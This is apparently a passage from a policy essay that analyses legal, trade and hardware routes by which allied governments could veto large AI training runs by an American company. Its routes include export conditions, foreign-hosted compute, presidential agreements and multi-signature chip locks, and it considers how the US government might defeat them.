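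The Pentagon has also proposed checking foreign influence in unclassified work. A draft rule in the Federal Register (2026) would require companies seeking contracts above $5 million to disclose foreign control or influence, and could require them to agree to reduce the risk within 90 days of winning the contract. The rule would exempt purchases of ordinary commercial products and services unless an official found a security risk. None of these rules makes an allied veto illegal for a company that does no sensitive government work.

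The Atomic Energy Act's limits on foreign control matter much less to a data center, even one that runs on nuclear power. Since 1954 the act has banned licenses for reactors that a foreigner owns, controls or dominates. The ban covers foreign governments as well as foreign companies, according to the text quoted by SelectUSA (2025), the federal office that promotes foreign investment. Regulators applied it strictly, and refused to license a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, according to *NRC Eases Foreign Ownership Restrictions, Opening US Nuclear Sector to Investment* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The American partner had left that project and only the French company EDF remained, according to K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026).

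Congress relaxed the ban in 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) lists 37 countries, including Britain and Japan, whose companies, citizens and governments may now control a reactor licensee. The Commission must first find that the license would not harm national security or public health and safety. The ban still applies in full to "production facilities," which include plants that separate plutonium. The rule took effect on July 7 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

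The act would affect an allied veto only if the AI company held a reactor license or controlled a company that did. Buying electricity from a reactor does not make a company a licensee. The amendment is more useful as a model, because Congress allowed allied control of a dangerous technology but left the decision on each license to an American agency.

### Conditions on chips and access to markets

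Foreign governments already block some decisions by American companies. In October 2000, General Electric agreed to buy Honeywell, another American manufacturer, for more than $40 billion. The Justice Department accepted the merger in May 2001 on condition that the companies sell Honeywell's helicopter-engine business and let a new competitor service some of Honeywell's other engines. But on July 3 the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, prohibited the merger. The Commission thought General Electric could drive out rivals by combining its jet engines and aircraft-leasing business with Honeywell's aircraft electronics.

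The Commission's authority came from European law, which covers mergers between companies with large enough sales in Europe, wherever their headquarters are. If the companies had merged anyway, they would have faced fines of up to a tenth of their worldwide revenue. American officials criticized the decision but could not overrule it, and the companies gave up. They could appeal only to European judges. In 2005 those judges found mistakes in much of the Commission's reasoning but upheld the ban because the companies competed directly in a few markets.

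This was an allied veto over a deal between two American companies, and it raised no question under the US Constitution. It worked because neither company could afford to lose its European customers. A threat to close the European market would have less effect on a company that planned to sell its model only in the United States, and none on a president who wanted the model for the government's own use.

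The European Union's AI Act uses the same kind of leverage but does not go as far. Since August 2025, developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the Texas case. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

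The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. But it doesn't need permission to train the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to three percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. Europe would have to amend the act to bar companies from selling models there that they trained despite an allied veto.

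Allies could also attach conditions to their exports of chipmaking equipment and materials. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of several related materials and tools. An export license could forbid the buyer to use the resulting chips in a covered training run without allied consent. The European Union lets its companies send most controlled goods to the United States under a general license, so it would first have to change that rule.

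Cutting off supplies would be a slow way to stop a training run in Texas, because the company already has its chips. It would do more to prevent later runs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite an estimate that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier work until 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears.

Congress could forbid American companies to accept these conditions, much as it barred them in 1977 from joining the Arab League's boycott of Israel. But such a ban would not make ASML deliver its machines. The President could retaliate more directly, since those machines depend on a light source made in San Diego. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A supply or market condition would therefore last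 only as long as the allies could withstand the retaliation.

### Computing on allied soil

If the company rents its computers in Britain, the British government can control them under British law, just as the United States can control computers in Texas. Parliament could require a license for large training runs, and officials could enforce the requirement by shutting off the power. If they refused a license, the company would have no claim under the US Constitution.

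American law can still reach an American company's business abroad, but the host country often prevails. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered the Fruehauf Corporation to stop its French subsidiary from delivering trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court in France, where the judges appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary for three months and complete the trailer order. The American government did not pursue the matter. In 1982 several European governments told companies to honor contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline despite President Reagan's ban, which he lifted that November.

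An allied government could likewise keep a data center under its control over U.S. objections. The United States could respond by refusing to export more chips to the ally or by penalizing the American parent company, but it could not run the machines without sending soldiers.

But the company could copy a partly trained model to Texas and finish it there. To prevent this, the ally would need to restrict exports of model weights and monitor the data center's network connections. The ally would have a strong veto over the runs it hosts, but the company could still do the whole run in Texas if it could find enough chips and electricity at home.

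### Computers that the American government owns

The government can also make promises about its own projects. If the President agreed not to run a large training project on federal computers without allied consent, no private company would lose the use of its property. The President would be deciding how to use the government's machines, so the objections about executing federal law against private parties would mostly not apply.

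In August 1943, President Roosevelt and the British Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, set a precedent for an allied veto when they secretly agreed at Quebec that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The agreement also provided for scientific cooperation, and British scientists soon joined the American project. Britain had to decide only once, in July 1945, when its representative on a joint committee in Washington formally consented to using the bomb against Japan.

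Britain gave up its veto in January 1948 as part of a new arrangement on information and uranium. Most members of Congress had not known about the veto when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most sharing of atomic secrets, and leading senators were shocked to learn of it in 1947. No court was ever involved. Roosevelt's promise held while both governments wanted the partnership, but Britain had no way to enforce it afterward.

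A similar promise about AI would be lawful and just as easy to end. The President could withdraw it in a day, and a later president could ignore it. Congress might try to make it permanent by denying money to projects that lack allied consent, but the President would object as Commander in Chief.

Physical control can make such a promise harder to break. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain's air force operated 60 American-made Thor missiles at bases in England. A launch required one key from a British officer and another from an American officer, and the Americans kept custody of the warheads. Neither government could fire a missile simply by abandoning the agreement. A computer chip could contain a similar two-key lock.

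### Chips that need several signatures

The lock would rely on digital signatures. For each ally's secret key, the chip would store a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot create them. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for approving software updates, and a chip could check permission for a training run in the same way:

1. The company describes the run in a file. A program turns the file into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the description.
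2. Each ally that consents signs the hash with its secret key.
3. A security processor beside the AI chip checks the signatures. It ignores unknown signers and repeated signatures from the same ally, and it unlocks the chip once it has counted two valid ones.

The chips must also detect when a training run is large, even though each chip performs only a tiny part of it. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each security processor counts its own chip's operations and sends its log with any data it passes to another chip. The receiving processor keeps the highest count for each source to avoid counting the same work twice. For a million chips, the log would take only about 30 megabytes.

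A company could try to evade the limit by stopping at 10²⁶ FLOP, saving the half-trained model and reloading it as a "new" run. The processors could delay this by holding outside data for three months unless an auditor had vouched for it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a company would then need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in steps.

Some of the technology for a veto built into chips already exists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reports in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that leading chips can block unapproved software and prove that their own software has not been altered. Some manufacturers also sell licenses that let them switch features off remotely. But the designers of commercial chips did not expect well-funded attackers with physical access to the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*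 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against governments among the unsolved research problems.

Petrie and Aarne's 2025 plan calls for much that had yet to be built, including a tamper-evident case, a security processor that outsiders can inspect, an accurate record of what the chips compute, and software that checks this record automatically. They estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, far less than a large data center. Time is a bigger problem than cost, because if manufacturers built the system into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier work. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster, but the resulting system would be easier to defeat.

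If Congress required every large data center to install such chips with allied keys, the company could raise the same constitutional objections about delegation, presidential control and the lack of a hearing. Federal law would again let two foreign refusals stop a training run in Texas, whether a judge or a chip enforced them.

It might also claim compensation for the hardware. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by making a landlord accept a cable company's wires and boxes, even though they took up very little space. But the Court distinguished rules that make landlords install equipment of their own, such as smoke detectors. A law requiring companies to buy chips with locks would therefore be easier to defend than one letting a foreign government attach its own device.

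Congress could reduce the other objections by requiring only a lock that an American agency controls and letting companies choose whether to add allied keys. That would probably be constitutional as long as the choice was real, but under *Skinner*, strong official pressure to add the keys could make adding them a government act.

### Whether a chip could hold against the US government

Because repealing a statute would not unlock the chips, the government would look for a way around the lock. It could try to force the manufacturer to help, since many chips accept any software that their maker has signed and the leading designers are American, or it could have outside experts break the lock. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case in March after someone else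 found a way into the phone. To prevent both methods, the allies would have to sign software updates as well as training runs, and the lock would have to withstand experts with physical access to the chips and plenty of time.

A tamper-evident case would only show the allies that someone had broken in. Petrie and Aarne explain that a guarantee about future use needs a chip that permanently disables itself before an attacker gets past the lock. Such a chip would also worry its owner, because a false alarm could destroy working hardware.

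The government could also get chips without locks by using older ones or having American factories make new ones. Making new ones would take time because, as Aarne and Petrie note, no country has the whole supply chain for advanced chips. They expect that a state able to make its own chips could leave such a system gradually, which would give the others a chance to react.

They suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so that no single government could switch off another's computers. This safeguard would weaken an allied veto. If the United States were one of those states, its license alone would allow the run in Texas. The allies would need chips that could not run on an American license alone, and an American company would have to agree to buy them.
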